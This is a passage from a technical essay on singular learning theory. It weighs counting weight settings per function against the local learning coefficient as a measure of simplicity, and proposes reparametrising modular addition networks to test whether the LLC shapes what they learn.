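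The limit shows why the lookup-table example is artificial. The designer has to write the table into the model, which makes ℓ large. Skalse's polynomial example does not require a built-in table.

*My impression of singular learning theory* sets out the counting view for weights stored as a finite number of bits. A function's complexity is the negative logarithm of the fraction of weight settings that compute it, so a function computed by one setting in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits. The probability that noisy gradient descent reaches a function should then depend only on the function's loss and complexity. The post raises the question of what the geometry of singularities adds to this view.

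One answer in the discussion uses the model θ₁θ₂x with a correct output of zero. Every point on the two lines where the loss is zero computes the same function, so counting by function can't show that training should end up near the crossing. The post's author replied that it can if all functions with a slope below some small η count as zero, because the region within about √η of the crossing contains only such functions and makes up almost all of the parameter settings that produce them. This underestimates how many of those settings lie farther out along the two lines. If both weights run from −1 to 1 and η = 0.001, the square reaching √η from the crossing in each direction holds only about 13% of them. The share near the crossing does approach 100% as η shrinks, but only slowly, and only if "near" means within a fixed distance.

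The author's more important reply was to ask why understanding generalisation requires knowing which parameter setting training finds, if all of them give the same function. This is hard to answer if generalisation is the only concern. Counting the settings that give nearly the same function amounts to measuring V(ε) at a single tolerance. λ may still be easier to estimate, since nobody can count the settings of a large network.

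Skalse's criticism mostly does not affect the distinction and recovery claims about internal structure, because they depend on measurements around each parameter. Two networks can compute the same function in different ways and have different LLCs, as in the two-unit tanh network. Counting by function groups these networks together, so only a measurement around each parameter can distinguish them. The criticism does imply that no one can interpret an LLC without knowing how the model turns weights into functions.

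### Every parametrisation, or the ones in use

The examples refute any version of the correspondence claimed to hold for every parametrisation. A designer can reverse the ranking of solutions by LLC without changing which functions the model can compute, so no theorem about singular models in general can show that a low LLC means a simple function, little stored information or good predictions on new inputs.

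The constructed models don't rule out a correspondence that holds for transformers and other architectures in use. The modular addition networks are evidence for one, since memorising had a higher local learning coefficient (LLC) than generalising. The argument from spare units gives part of a reason to expect this, but it equates simplicity with needing few units. The number of units doesn't distinguish memorising from following a rule, because a hundred units can do either.

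Reparametrising real networks would test whether the LLC affects training or is only correlated with simplicity. For example, one could write some weights of a modular addition network as s·|s|, where s is the trained parameter. The network could still represent the same functions, but solutions where those weights are zero would have a lower LLC. Ziyin's regression experiments with products of weights already suggest that such changes affect what a model learns. One could then choose a reparametrisation that gives memorising a lower LLC than learning the rule, while matching the starting function and training speed as closely as possible. If networks memorised more often as a result, the LLC would have predicted the change. If they still learned the rule, something other than the LLC would have to explain why they learn the simpler solution.
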